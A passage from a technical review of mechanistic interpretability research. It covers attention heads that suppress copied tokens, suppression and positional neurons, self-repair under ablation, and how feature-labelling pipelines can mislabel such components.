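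Editing can also identify a less obvious trigger. In one example sentence, John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to an unnamed person. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, and GPT-2 predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier research had found that the induction heads supply a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not established what the signal was. Some of the SAE latents suggested that it encoded whether the name had first come before or after "and". To test this, the researchers replaced the output of the two relevant attention layers at the second "John" with their output on edited sentences. They measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" survived, relative to removing the output. Edits that changed the names and added filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93 per cent, whereas changing only "and" to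 "alongside" preserved 43 per cent.

Each edit requires a new run and, more importantly, a guess about what to change. In the Ivory Coast example, editing "chikumbuso" would directly test the proposed cause, but Luger and colleagues report replacing only the name of the country.

**Active latents.** The last option is to give the explainer the latents that are active at both ends of an attention link, along with the tokens. Of the four remedies, only this one would have shown the Zambian information at "a". It requires a large dictionary of latents and produces a lot of material. With 50 active latents at each position, a single attention score has 2,500 terms to rank. Luger and colleagues released a tool that can break down an attention link this way, but the release doesn't include the function they used to find the earlier head.

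The list is also only as accurate as the labels on the latents, which typically come from pipelines that use short text windows. Such pipelines handle concept labels like "Zambian" well. If the important latent had been computational and had a misleading label, the description of the head would have repeated the error.

*Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* calculates connections between latents from the attention weights in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, without running the model, so it doesn't need exemplars. The connections were often somewhat meaningful, but they were generally easier to interpret in the OV circuits than in the QK circuits. The method is therefore weaker at explaining why a head attends to a token, which is also what a short text window doesn't show.

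## Components that suppress predictions

Some attention heads find a repeated token much as an induction head does, then make the model less likely to predict it. Olsson and colleagues noticed such heads in 2022, and two of the ten best prefix-matching heads in Şahin and colleagues' model behaved this way. (The same-set suppression head instead suppresses attention between tokens.) The best-studied case is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues set out to describe what this head does on ordinary web text, not just in one task.

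### How L10H7 works

They call the head's main role copy suppression and divide it into three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already occurs in the text.
2. L10H7 attends from the current position to that earlier occurrence.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

For the prompt "All's fair in love and", the model's top prediction before layer 10 is a second "love". At "and", the head's query encodes this prediction and matches the key at "love", so the head attends to "love" and lowers its logit. This makes "war" more likely, even if the head doesn't change the logit of "war". In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the logit of a third "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

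To see how typical this is, the team sampled from the 5 per cent of positions where L10H7 mattered most, which account for half of its reduction of the model's loss. In 80 per cent of the sampled cases, the same token was among the model's top ten predictions at the head's input, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most.

The team's examples, which include "love", "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine", share no subject. A functional label would be "when the model is about to repeat a word from the text, lowers [that word]". The trigger is harder to find than an induction head's, because it is a prediction inside the model. The complete text would show an explainer that "love" had already appeared, but not that the model's earlier layers predict it after "and". Researchers read such predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to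 the residual stream partway through the model. A pipeline could print the result beside each exemplar.

Studies of attention heads on narrow tasks have suggested labels narrower than the operations the heads may perform. Earlier work credited heads such as L10H7 with suppressing false statements in a prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) points out that a head that suppresses copying in general would suppress a true statement too. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 opposed the induction pattern more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. This result favours the general account, since random tokens contain no statements.

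### Evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues checked steps 2 and 3 directly in the head's matrices. They represented each vocabulary token s by a vector m(s), the output of the model's first MLP for that token alone. If the head attends to s, its effect on the logit of token t is, up to scaling,

u(t) · O V m(s)

For a copying head, this is largest when t is s, whereas for L10H7 it should be most negative when t is s. For 84.70 per cent of choices of s, s was among the ten most lowered of the 50,257 tokens, and for 98.86 per cent it was in the lowest 5 per cent of the vocabulary. In real text, when the head put more than a tenth of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most lowered 78.24 per cent of the time.

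For the QK circuit, the query should represent a predicted token p, so the team used p's unembedding vector:

(Q u(p)) · (K m(s))

For 95.72 per cent of tokens p, the highest-scoring s was p itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this could also happen if the head simply matched any token with itself. But the match was much less consistent when m(p) replaced u(p), so that the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one.

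### What "76.9 per cent explained" means

The weights show what the head can do in an idealised setting. To measure how much of its actual behaviour copy suppression accounts for, the team deleted everything else from the head's output and checked how much the model's predictions changed. They call this copy-suppression-preserving ablation.

The head collects vectors from earlier tokens. The ablation keeps only the vectors from the 5 per cent of tokens that the logit lens ranks as most likely to come next, and replaces the others with averages. It then reduces each remaining vector to the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. In the "love" example, this leaves the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love".

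The comparison is with mean ablation, which replaces the head's whole direct contribution with an average. The team measured the distance between the original prediction π and the altered one π′ by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

D = Σₜ π(t) ln(π(t)/π′(t))

Suppose the intact model gives "war" 60 per cent, "love" 20 per cent and everything else 20 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) With the head's contribution averaged out, these become 45, 40 and 15 per cent, and D is 0.0915. With only copy suppression kept, they are 54, 28 and 18 per cent, and D is 0.0170. The share explained is

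1 − 0.0170/0.0915 ≈ 81 per cent

The team averaged each D over the whole sample of real web text before dividing, and got 76.9 per cent. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2 per cent of its effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1 per cent. Most of the loss therefore comes from the second restriction, probably because the head also suppresses related words, such as "prison" after "prisons".

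The description recovers 82 per cent of L10H7's effect when measured by the average change in the model's loss, but only 45 per cent when measured by the absolute change at each token, which prevents gains and losses from cancelling. The test is also fairly lenient, since similar restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though none scored as high.

The largest omission is when and how strongly the head acts, which the ablation does not predict because it takes the attention weights from the real run. In a stricter version, the team recomputed the attention using only the unembedding directions of the tokens in question, and the share explained fell to 25 per cent. It rose to 61 per cent when they included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. Some other part of the residual stream, which they could not identify,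 also influences the attention.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an outside assessment, likewise treats the boundary between suppressing and permitting a copy as unknown, and says nobody has tested whether a stronger copying signal produces stronger suppression. McDougall and colleagues did test part of this. When they scaled up the signal from the copying heads in a task about names, L10H7's attention score for the copied name rose.

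Many of the tokens that the head's weights fail to suppress are function words such as "of", "the" and "their", and the label could already include this limit. Although the head helps on average, it makes the correct token less likely almost as often as it makes it more likely, which is harder to put into a label.

### Neurons that oppose their own trigger

A neuron can also suppress the prediction of a token, and a concept label for such a neuron can predict every activation but get the effect backwards. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to at most five tokens regardless of context. Each of these tokens had to activate the neuron at least 95 per cent of the time, and together they had to account for at least 95 per cent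 of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which each responded to variants of a single word.

The team then projected each detector's output weights onto the vocabulary. In over 80 per cent of cases, the weights pointed away from the tokens that activated the detector. Three examples from the largest model show this pattern.

| Active on | Among the most promoted | Among the most suppressed |
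|---|---|---|
| "title", "titles" | "holder", "holders", "sponsor" | "title", "titles" |
| "weather", "Weather" | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather", "Weather" |
| "school", "schools" | "girl", "boy", "district" | "school", "schools" |

The label "weather" would give the second neuron a nearly perfect simulation score. But someone who amplified the neuron to make the model write about the weather would directly suppress "weather" and promote "patterns". The promoted tokens alone correctly suggest that the neuron completes phrases such as "weather patterns", but only the suppressed tokens show the other half of its direct effect, which is to suppress "weather".

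Voita and colleagues interpret the negative half as erasure. The residual stream starts out representing the current token and must end up representing the next one, so removing the current token's identity helps the model. "Erasure" seems a better description than "suppressing predictions", because these neurons are in the first half of the network, where a direct effect on the logits is weak evidence about the final output. A later section covers depletion neurons, a wider class whose output opposes what they read.

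### Suppression neurons near the output

In the last layers, a neuron's direct effect on the logits is a much better guide to what it does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports many neurons in these layers whose main effect is to make a set of related tokens less likely. One does this to tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another to whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.

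These suppression neurons can be found from the weights alone, by computing each neuron's effect on every vocabulary token and examining the shape of the resulting distribution. If a neuron lowers 300 of 50,000 tokens by one unit and leaves the rest unchanged, the distribution has a long left tail. Its skew, which measures asymmetry, is −12.8, and its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 165, compared with 0 and 3 for a bell curve. A prediction neuron that raises the same 300 tokens has the same kurtosis but a skew of +12.8.

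A list of this neuron's ten most promoted tokens would be useless because the neuron has zero effect on the remaining 49,700 tokens. In a real neuron, those effects would be small and uneven, so the top ten would be whichever tokens happened to rank highest. The ten most suppressed tokens would all be years, but Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives its explainer only the most promoted tokens.

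The text itself can also mislead the explainer, because Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. If an explainer is shown a year after each token that activates a year-suppressing neuron, it would reasonably label the neuron as predicting years. Gurnee and colleagues guess that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set combine to give a better-calibrated estimate.

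In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layers onwards, until suppression neurons abruptly became the more common kind at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts both kinds of neuron in newer models, including looped ones, which run a block of layers repeatedly. In most of the looped models, both kinds tend to be in the final layers, which run only once, but one, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block.

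Some recent work gives suppressed tokens the same weight as promoted ones. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched four models for units connected with judging statements true or false, and accepted a unit if words for truth or falsity appeared at either end of its token ranking. The classification prompt in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) has a category for groups of neurons that suppress "one ordinary, topically plausible word or word family".

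Neurons in Llama and Gemma models can have large negative activations. A negative activation reverses a neuron's output, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its ranking. An explainer therefore needs the sign of the activation as well as both ends of the ranking.

### Self-repair, or why ablation misleads

Ablating a component can understate its direct effect when a later component suppresses its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one that depends on it adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also removes the second's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though the first component's direct contribution was x. The model seems to have repaired 0.7x of the damage. Self-repair is the general name for such compensation by later components.

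Researchers first observed this suppression in GPT-2 Small on the shopping sentences described earlier, in which one of two named people hands something to the other. If Mary hands over the milk, the answer is "John". Three "name mover" heads copy "John" to the output. L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer, L11H10, then lower the score for "John" because it is the name being predicted. Ablating these two heads strengthens the model's preference for the right answer in this task, so they had looked like heads that favour the wrong name.

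McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and compared every later component's contribution to the preference for "John" before (x) and after (y). The share of self-repair due to component c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

The two suppressing heads together accounted for 39 per cent. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little in the intact model but start copying "John" when the name movers are removed. The suppressing heads also compensate for each other. Without L10H7, L11H10 receives the prediction at full strength and suppresses it more, so ablating L10H7 alone understates its role.

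Ordinary ablation is also poor at finding backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 Small, including eight known backups. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they were ranked by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed, the figure was 94 per cent.

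Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later units respond in proportion to an earlier signal all the time, and ablation merely exposes this. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. They varied that signal by a dose λ, which is 1 in normal running, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it is fully reversed. The contribution of a later unit to the verdict was roughly a straight line,

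E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the unit's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to it. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of them it was negative. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. A unit that switched on only after serious damage would not have behaved this way.

A unit with a negative slope does not necessarily suppress anything in the intact model. With γ = −1, a unit whose own value is 0.3 contributes −0.7 normally and +0.3 when the signal is neutral, so it is a suppressor in the intact model. A unit whose own value is 1 contributes nothing normally and +1 when the signal is neutral, like a backup head. Ahmad and colleagues call both "counterweights". A functional label would have to distinguish them, which requires knowing the unit's normal contribution as well as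 its slope.

### Suppression in larger and newer models

McDougall and colleagues found heads like L10H7 in GPT-2 Medium and weaker cases in Pythia. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied how far the pattern extends to larger models, using the same kinds of weight test to identify copy-suppression heads. They measured how much these heads reduce the intact model's preference for the correct name on the task with two names. The reduction was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, or 25 per cent of the final preference, and 0.2 logits in Pythia-12B, or 5 per cent.

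The difference is visible in self-repair. The team ablated copying heads until each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The remaining components made up for slightly more than the full loss in the 410M model, but in the 12B model about 0.38 logits were still missing at the output. When suppression is weaker, removing a copying head lifts less of it, so less of the loss is offset, though backup heads also compensated less in the larger models.

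Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name peaked before the last layer and then fell, whereas in the two largest it was highest at the output. This evidence comes from one task, and tests developed on GPT-2 Small may miss some of the heads that suppress copying in a model a hundred times its size.

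The order in which copying and suppression develop during training fits the idea that suppression corrects copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested three small Pythia models on the same kind of sentence at different points in training. Early on, the models preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. At its worst, the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 32 per cent of the time. At that point, the head that later suppresses the repeated name put less than 1 per cent of its attention on that name's second mention. A thousand training steps later, it put 85 per cent there. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model raised its accuracy to 69 per cent.

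The Pythia head probably needs a different label from L10H7, even though both lower the token they attend to. L10H7 lowers the name the model is about to predict, which in the trained model is the correct one. The Pythia head lowers the repeated name, so its trigger may be repetition. Dahiya and Blondin selected it by its effect and do not report which name the earlier layers favour at that point, so a prediction could still be the trigger. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a clearer case of the same effect with another trigger, in which one head in a small sorting model opposes what another head copies but has no access to that head's output.

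Newer models also have heads that suppress an answer when the prompt negates it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines a head in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that suppresses variants of "Red" when negation rules that answer out. The head promoted tokens related to black, but the model's new answer was "Blue", which presumably came from another component. A label based on the promoted tokens would therefore miss the head's contribution, which was to suppress "Red".

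One head can also both promote and suppress tokens. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, counts a head as promoting if it raises the first token of the subject or of any answer, and as suppressing if it lowers any of these tokens. A head can therefore do both on a single input, and a label with only one verb would be incomplete.

Whole layers can also oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. The effect occurs without any ablation, and a layer corrects the previous layer more when that layer has written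 more strongly.

This effect is probably not copy suppression on a larger scale, because it was absent in GPT-2, where copy suppression is best documented, and the reversed vectors need not represent predicted tokens. It still affects labelling, because a latent taken from one layer's output may represent content that the next layer partly removes. Patrawala and colleagues think this could help explain why descriptions of SAE latents are often unspecific and why steering with these latents requires such strong amplification.

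## Components that track position

Some components depend mainly on a token's position, whereas copying and suppression depend on a particular token. A model can measure position from the start of the text, the last sentence or paragraph break, or the start of the current line.

Suppose someone wraps the Gettysburg Address into lines of at most 40 characters. The word "Now" is the 31st word of the text and the first word of the second sentence, and it ends 26 characters into the fifth line. A component can track any one of these positions and ignore the other two.

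| Position measured from | Unit | Visible in a short excerpt? | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | tokens | no | mutual information |
| Last sentence or paragraph break | tokens | only if the excerpt includes the break | rank correlation |
| Start of the line | characters | only if the excerpt includes the line break | tuning curve |

### Why excerpts hide the position

A neuron might be active on only the first 500 tokens of every text. Exemplars don't show token positions, so an excerpt that starts at token 100 looks the same as one that starts at token 1,500. The explainer would receive passages in which the neuron is active on every token and describe whatever they happen to share, such as "background information" if the corpus consists of news reports. If the model processed only 256 tokens at a time, the neuron would always be active.

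The tokens that positional neurons promote don't help to label them either. Voita and colleagues found that the output weights of strongly positional neurons in OPT models do not seem to encode meaningful sets of next tokens.

As with distant triggers, scoring on cropped text can favour the wrong label. A scorer given the label "active on the first 500 tokens" can only guess whether the component is active if the crop doesn't show where its tokens fall in the full text.

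Beside each exemplar, a pipeline could print the token's position in the text, its distance from the last break and the number of characters since the last line break. It could also test whether the component tracks position before calling the explainer. The tests below need only the component's activations and the positions where they occurred.

### Mutual information with position in the text

Mutual information measures how much knowing a token's position reduces the uncertainty about whether a neuron is active. Voita and colleagues computed it for OPT on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of mathematics problems and a collection of code. Let f(i) be the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position i, and let f be the average of f(i) over all T positions. The mutual information is

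I = (1/T) Σᵢ [f(i) ln(f(i)/f) + (1 − f(i)) ln((1 − f(i))/(1 − f))]

If the neuron is equally active at every position, f(i) always equals f and I is zero. The team counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05.

Two invented neurons are each active on a quarter of all tokens. One is active on exactly the first quarter of every text. Its bracket is ln 4 (1.386) in that quarter and ln(4/3) (0.288) elsewhere, so the average, I, is about 0.56 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The other is active on 30 per cent of tokens in the first half of a text and 20 per cent in the second half. Its brackets are 0.0064 and 0.0070, so I is about 0.007, far below the threshold.

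A fixed threshold can miss neurons that respond to a very narrow range of positions. A neuron active on exactly the first three positions depends entirely on position, but its mutual information is only 0.011 because it is nearly always inactive, so knowing the position removes little uncertainty about its activity. With natural logarithms, the range has to cover at least 18 of the 2,048 positions to pass. This matters because Voita and colleagues began looking for positional neurons after noticing some that were active only on the first few tokens. Dividing the mutual information by its largest possible value, the entropy of the neuron's on-off activity, would fix this. The three-position and first-quarter neurons would both score 1, and the neuron with a slight preference for the first half would score 0.012.

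In OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons oscillate, switching on and off repeatedly as the position increases. The clearest ones are active at every position in certain ranges and at no others, regardless of the text. Other positional neurons are active only before or only after some point. The larger models have no oscillating neurons and use less exact patterns, which Voita and colleagues take as a sign that these models rely less on absolute position. Larger models may instead spread the same information over many neurons, none of which depends on position strongly enough to pass a test of individual neurons.

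The team also trained small OPT models. Oscillating neurons appeared in a model trained for 300,000 batches but not in those trained for 50,000 or 150,000. A model trained without any positional encoding still developed strongly positional neurons, though none that oscillated. A model can infer position without an encoding because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. For example, if a head at position i spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives a weight of 1/i, so the head's output can indicate the position.

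The OPT study recorded only whether neurons were active, so it shows which neurons depend on position but not what the model uses them for.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, which makes position easy to isolate before the first layer. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, studied the positional latents of an SAE trained on this sum in GPT-2 Small. If e(t) is the token's embedding, p(i) the position vector and r the latent's encoder weights, the latent's activation is

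f(r · e(t) + r · p(i) + b)

The contribution of position, r · p(i), doesn't depend on the text. Researchers can compute it for every position from the weights alone and compare its range with the range of r · e(t) over the vocabulary. If the first range is large and the second small, the latent tracks position. The first attention layer mixes the two parts, so after it researchers have to return to statistical tests.

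### Rank correlation with the distance from a break

Sun and colleagues searched for positional latents among the frequently active latents of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured each token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between each of these distances and the residual stream's component along each latent's decoder direction.

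Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the values. For n values without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a token's rank by distance and its rank by the latent's direction. If five successive tokens in a sentence have values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 2 and 7, then every d is zero and ρ is 1, even though the rise is far from a straight line. The team classified a latent as tracking a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text if the absolute value of ρ was above 0.4. In each case, the latents above this threshold formed a clear group of outliers.

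Taking the absolute value admits both latents that are strongest just after a break and latents that strengthen with distance from it, so the label should specify which kind it describes. The test also measures the direction at every token, including those where the latent is inactive, because Sun and colleagues expected the direction to carry positional information below the latent's threshold too. A latent can therefore pass the test even if the pattern is less clear in its activations, which are all that an explainer is shown.

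Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. The team suggests that position is always useful for prediction. For instance, predicting a full stop requires some information about how long the sentence already is.

Full stops and newlines don't always mark the ends of sentences and paragraphs. A count that restarts at each full stop will wrongly restart after "Dr." and continue past a question mark. Such errors should mostly weaken a real correlation rather than create a false one.

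More seriously, the two distances are correlated, because most paragraphs end with a full stop. In a text of one-sentence paragraphs, they would be identical. Latents that correlated strongly with one distance tended to correlate with the other, so Sun and colleagues plotted the two correlations against each other for every latent. Their test with extra line breaks, described earlier, is more informative because it changes the newline count without changing where the real paragraphs begin.

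### Tuning curves for position in a line

Rank correlation fails for a component that is active only in the middle of a range. If the activations at five successive positions rank 1, 4, 5, 3, 2, then ρ is only 0.1. A tuning curve (the term comes from neuroscience) plots the average activation at each position, so it shows such a component clearly.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses tuning curves to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, so it has to learn how long each token is.

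The researchers removed all newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. This separates a word's position from its meaning. In the Gettysburg Address, "our" ends 34 characters into its line when the width is 40 and 13 characters into its line when the width is 20. A latent that responded to the word would be active in both places, while one that tracked line position would not.

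Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average activation of each latent in a dictionary of 10 million at each character count in a line. For ten latents, the average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges grew wider further along the line. They compare these latents to place cells, which are brain cells in mice that are active when the animal is in a particular location.

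They then tested whether the model uses this information. They averaged the residual stream for each character count, found the few directions along which these averages vary most, and ablated those directions in an early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions to track position, because ablating general-purpose directions would have made other predictions worse as well.

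The researchers also changed the count directly. One prompt had an implied line width of 50 and stopped after 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its leading space and final full stop, so it didn't fit and the model correctly predicted a newline. They then replaced the part of the residual stream that encoded the count with its average at other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. For example, the word would fit at a count of 38.

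In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open models. They ranked SAE latents by how much their average activation varied with line position. A latent in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B peaked near character 62, and one in layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B peaked near character 69. In both models, the peaks of the top 20 latents covered almost the whole line.

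Sinii and Balagansky also compared tuning curves with the latents' automatic labels. They found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position, though they do not report a frequency. One would expect this when the exemplars include no position numbers.

The latents' role is less certain because they wrapped every line at 150 characters, so a latent that counts the characters so far and one that counts the characters remaining would both peak at a fixed place in the line. A latent that peaks 60 characters into the line could be tracking either that distance or the roughly 90 characters left. Wrapping the same text at 100 characters would distinguish the two, since the peak would stay near 60 if the latent counts characters so far and move to around 10 if it counts characters remaining.

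Models vary in this ability. The GPT-2 models, from Small to XL, predicted a newline in the right place only 12 to 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 64 per cent for Pythia-410m, which is much smaller than GPT-2 XL, and 71 to 78 per cent for Gemma 2 models. Line position was also harder to read from GPT-2's activations. Much of the early work on labelling used GPT-2, where there would have been fewer clear cases of position tracking to find.

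Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked whether finding position-tracking units requires a learned dictionary. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, they found eight transcoder latents with clean peaks at particular line positions. Seven followed the tuning curve of a single MLP neuron.

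A matching tuning curve alone is weak evidence that a latent and a neuron do the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which gives about 20,000 candidates in one layer, and some are likely to peak in roughly the right place by chance. Comparing weights is a better check. Most of the latents also matched their neuron in both input and output weights, but one resembled its neuron only in its tuning curve.

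These results suggest that researchers could label many line-position neurons directly if they treat positive and negative activations separately. One match involves a neuron's negative activations, which a pipeline that selects only the highest values would never show to the explainer. However, a study of another layer of the same model found that matched latents are active only about a third as often as their neurons. A position label that fits the latent may therefore leave out some of what activates the neuron.

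### Codes that need several units

A single positional unit often gives little information about the exact position. The oscillating neurons in OPT show why a group can give more. In a hypothetical example, three neurons are each active for three positions and then inactive for three, and each neuron's pattern starts one position after the previous neuron's.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
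|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | on | on | on | off | off | off | on |
| Neuron B | off | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| Neuron C | off | off | on | on | on | off | off |

Neuron A alone distinguishes only two halves of the cycle. The three neurons together give a different combination for each of the first six positions. Position 7 repeats position 1, so the model also needs neurons with broader ranges to tell the cycles apart. Voita and colleagues found ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model. Their patterns were similar apart from a shift, and the shifts were spaced so that the ten neurons covered all positions without redundancy.

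The line-position latents in Claude Haiku 3.5 also encode position through differences in strength. Suppose one latent peaks at 45 characters and another at 55, and each falls steadily to zero over ten characters on either side. If the first is at 70 per cent of its maximum activation, the character count could be 42 or 48. If the second is at 30 per cent, the count must be 48, because the second would be inactive at 42. In the real model, about two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and the ten together closely reproduce the average residual stream for all 150 counts.

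These averages lie along a curve that twists through the residual stream, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues describe the latents as points along this curve. A curve can keep neighbouring counts well apart without using very long vectors for high counts, which a straight line cannot do.

Several attention heads jointly build the count. Five heads in the first layer predict it fairly accurately (an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers do slightly better (0.97). Each first-layer head contributes a rough estimate based on the number of tokens since the newline, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens.

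Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. A newline token carries information about the width of the line it ends. A boundary head's QK circuit matches the current count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full. If the offset were 5, a count of 45 would match a width of 50, and a count of 75 would match a width of 80.

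This is an operation in the strict sense used earlier, because the comparison stays the same while the width changes. A latent for 35 to 55 characters, by contrast, has a fixed content that one can state as a range. "Tracks position" therefore covers both components that represent a position and components that compute with one. (The line width head mentioned earlier also has unrelated behaviours, which come up in the section on testing functional labels.)

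A single boundary head is also ambiguous, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of three heads' outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. A label for one head, such as "the line is nearly full", describes when that head is active but not how precisely the heads together measure the remaining space.

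For such groups, a useful label would name both the shared quantity and the unit's part in encoding it, for instance "characters since the last newline; peaks near 45; one of ten". Labelling each unit separately hides that ten database entries describe one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". Describing the whole curve avoids it, but researchers must first know which quantity the curve encodes, and Gurnee and colleagues needed considerable work to find that out.

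### Titles come first, and other confounds

A component can depend statistically on position because it responds to content that usually occurs at certain positions. Titles come at the start of articles, licences at the start of computer programs and greetings at the start of letters. Suppose a neuron responds to encyclopedia titles and opening definitions, and is active on exactly the first 20 tokens of every Wikipedia article. On Wikipedia alone, its mutual information with position is 0.055, which is high enough for it to be classified as positional.

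Using several kinds of text helps distinguish position from content. If Wikipedia makes up a third of the data and the neuron is inactive in code and mathematics, its mutual information falls to 0.016. Comparing f(i) across the three kinds of text is even better. Voita and colleagues found that the strongest oscillating neurons had the same pattern in all three, which is hard to explain by content. The comparison is less decisive for neurons active at the start of a text, because articles, programs and mathematics problems all have recognisable openings.

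Starting the model's input in the middle of a document helps test whether a neuron tracks position or responds to the text that usually opens documents, such as titles. A neuron that tracks position should still be active on the first 20 tokens, while one that responds to titles should be inactive. Shuffling the tokens is a more disruptive control that scatters the title through the text. It suits components that track position from the start of the text, but it destroys the sentences and paragraphs that other latents depend on.

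A special marker at the start of the text can cause a similar problem. In OPT, this marker accounted for most of the activations of many neurons, and Voita and colleagues excluded it when they searched for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron active only on the marker could be responding to the marker or to the first position. Moving the marker later in the text, or removing it, would help distinguish the two.

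### Row and column latents in vision transformers

Shuffling is easier to apply to images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the contents of 196 patches in a 14-by-14 grid while leaving each position signal unchanged. Neighbouring patches often look alike, so without shuffling, their activations might be similar because of their content. After shuffling, any remaining spatial pattern has to come from the position signal.

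The team first studied models that add a learned position vector to each patch at the input, as GPT-2 does for tokens. For each of four models, they trained an SAE on the residual stream entering the third block. They measured how selective each latent was for rows by dividing its average activation in the row where it was most active by its average over the whole grid. A latent active in only one row scores 14, and one equally active in two rows scores 7. They measured selectivity for columns the same way, and kept the most selective row and column latents for each of the 196 grid positions.

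This left about 20 of the 3,840 latents in each model. In the main model, nine row latents each covered one or two rows, nine column latents each covered one or two columns, and together they tiled the grid in order. Like the line-position latents in Claude, they identify a place only in combination, by the intersection of a row band and a column band.

Ablation confirmed that the positional latents carry most of the position information. A simple classifier could read a patch's exact position from the main model's activations 99.7 per cent of the time. Setting the positional latents to zero reduced this to 22.9 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random latents left it at 99.1 per cent. Removing only the row latents greatly reduced accuracy for the row but hardly affected accuracy for the column, and removing only the column latents had the opposite effect.

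Mannes and colleagues also found that most of the loss of spatial structure came only when they removed the last few latents in the set. Ablating positional components one at a time could therefore make each look unimportant.

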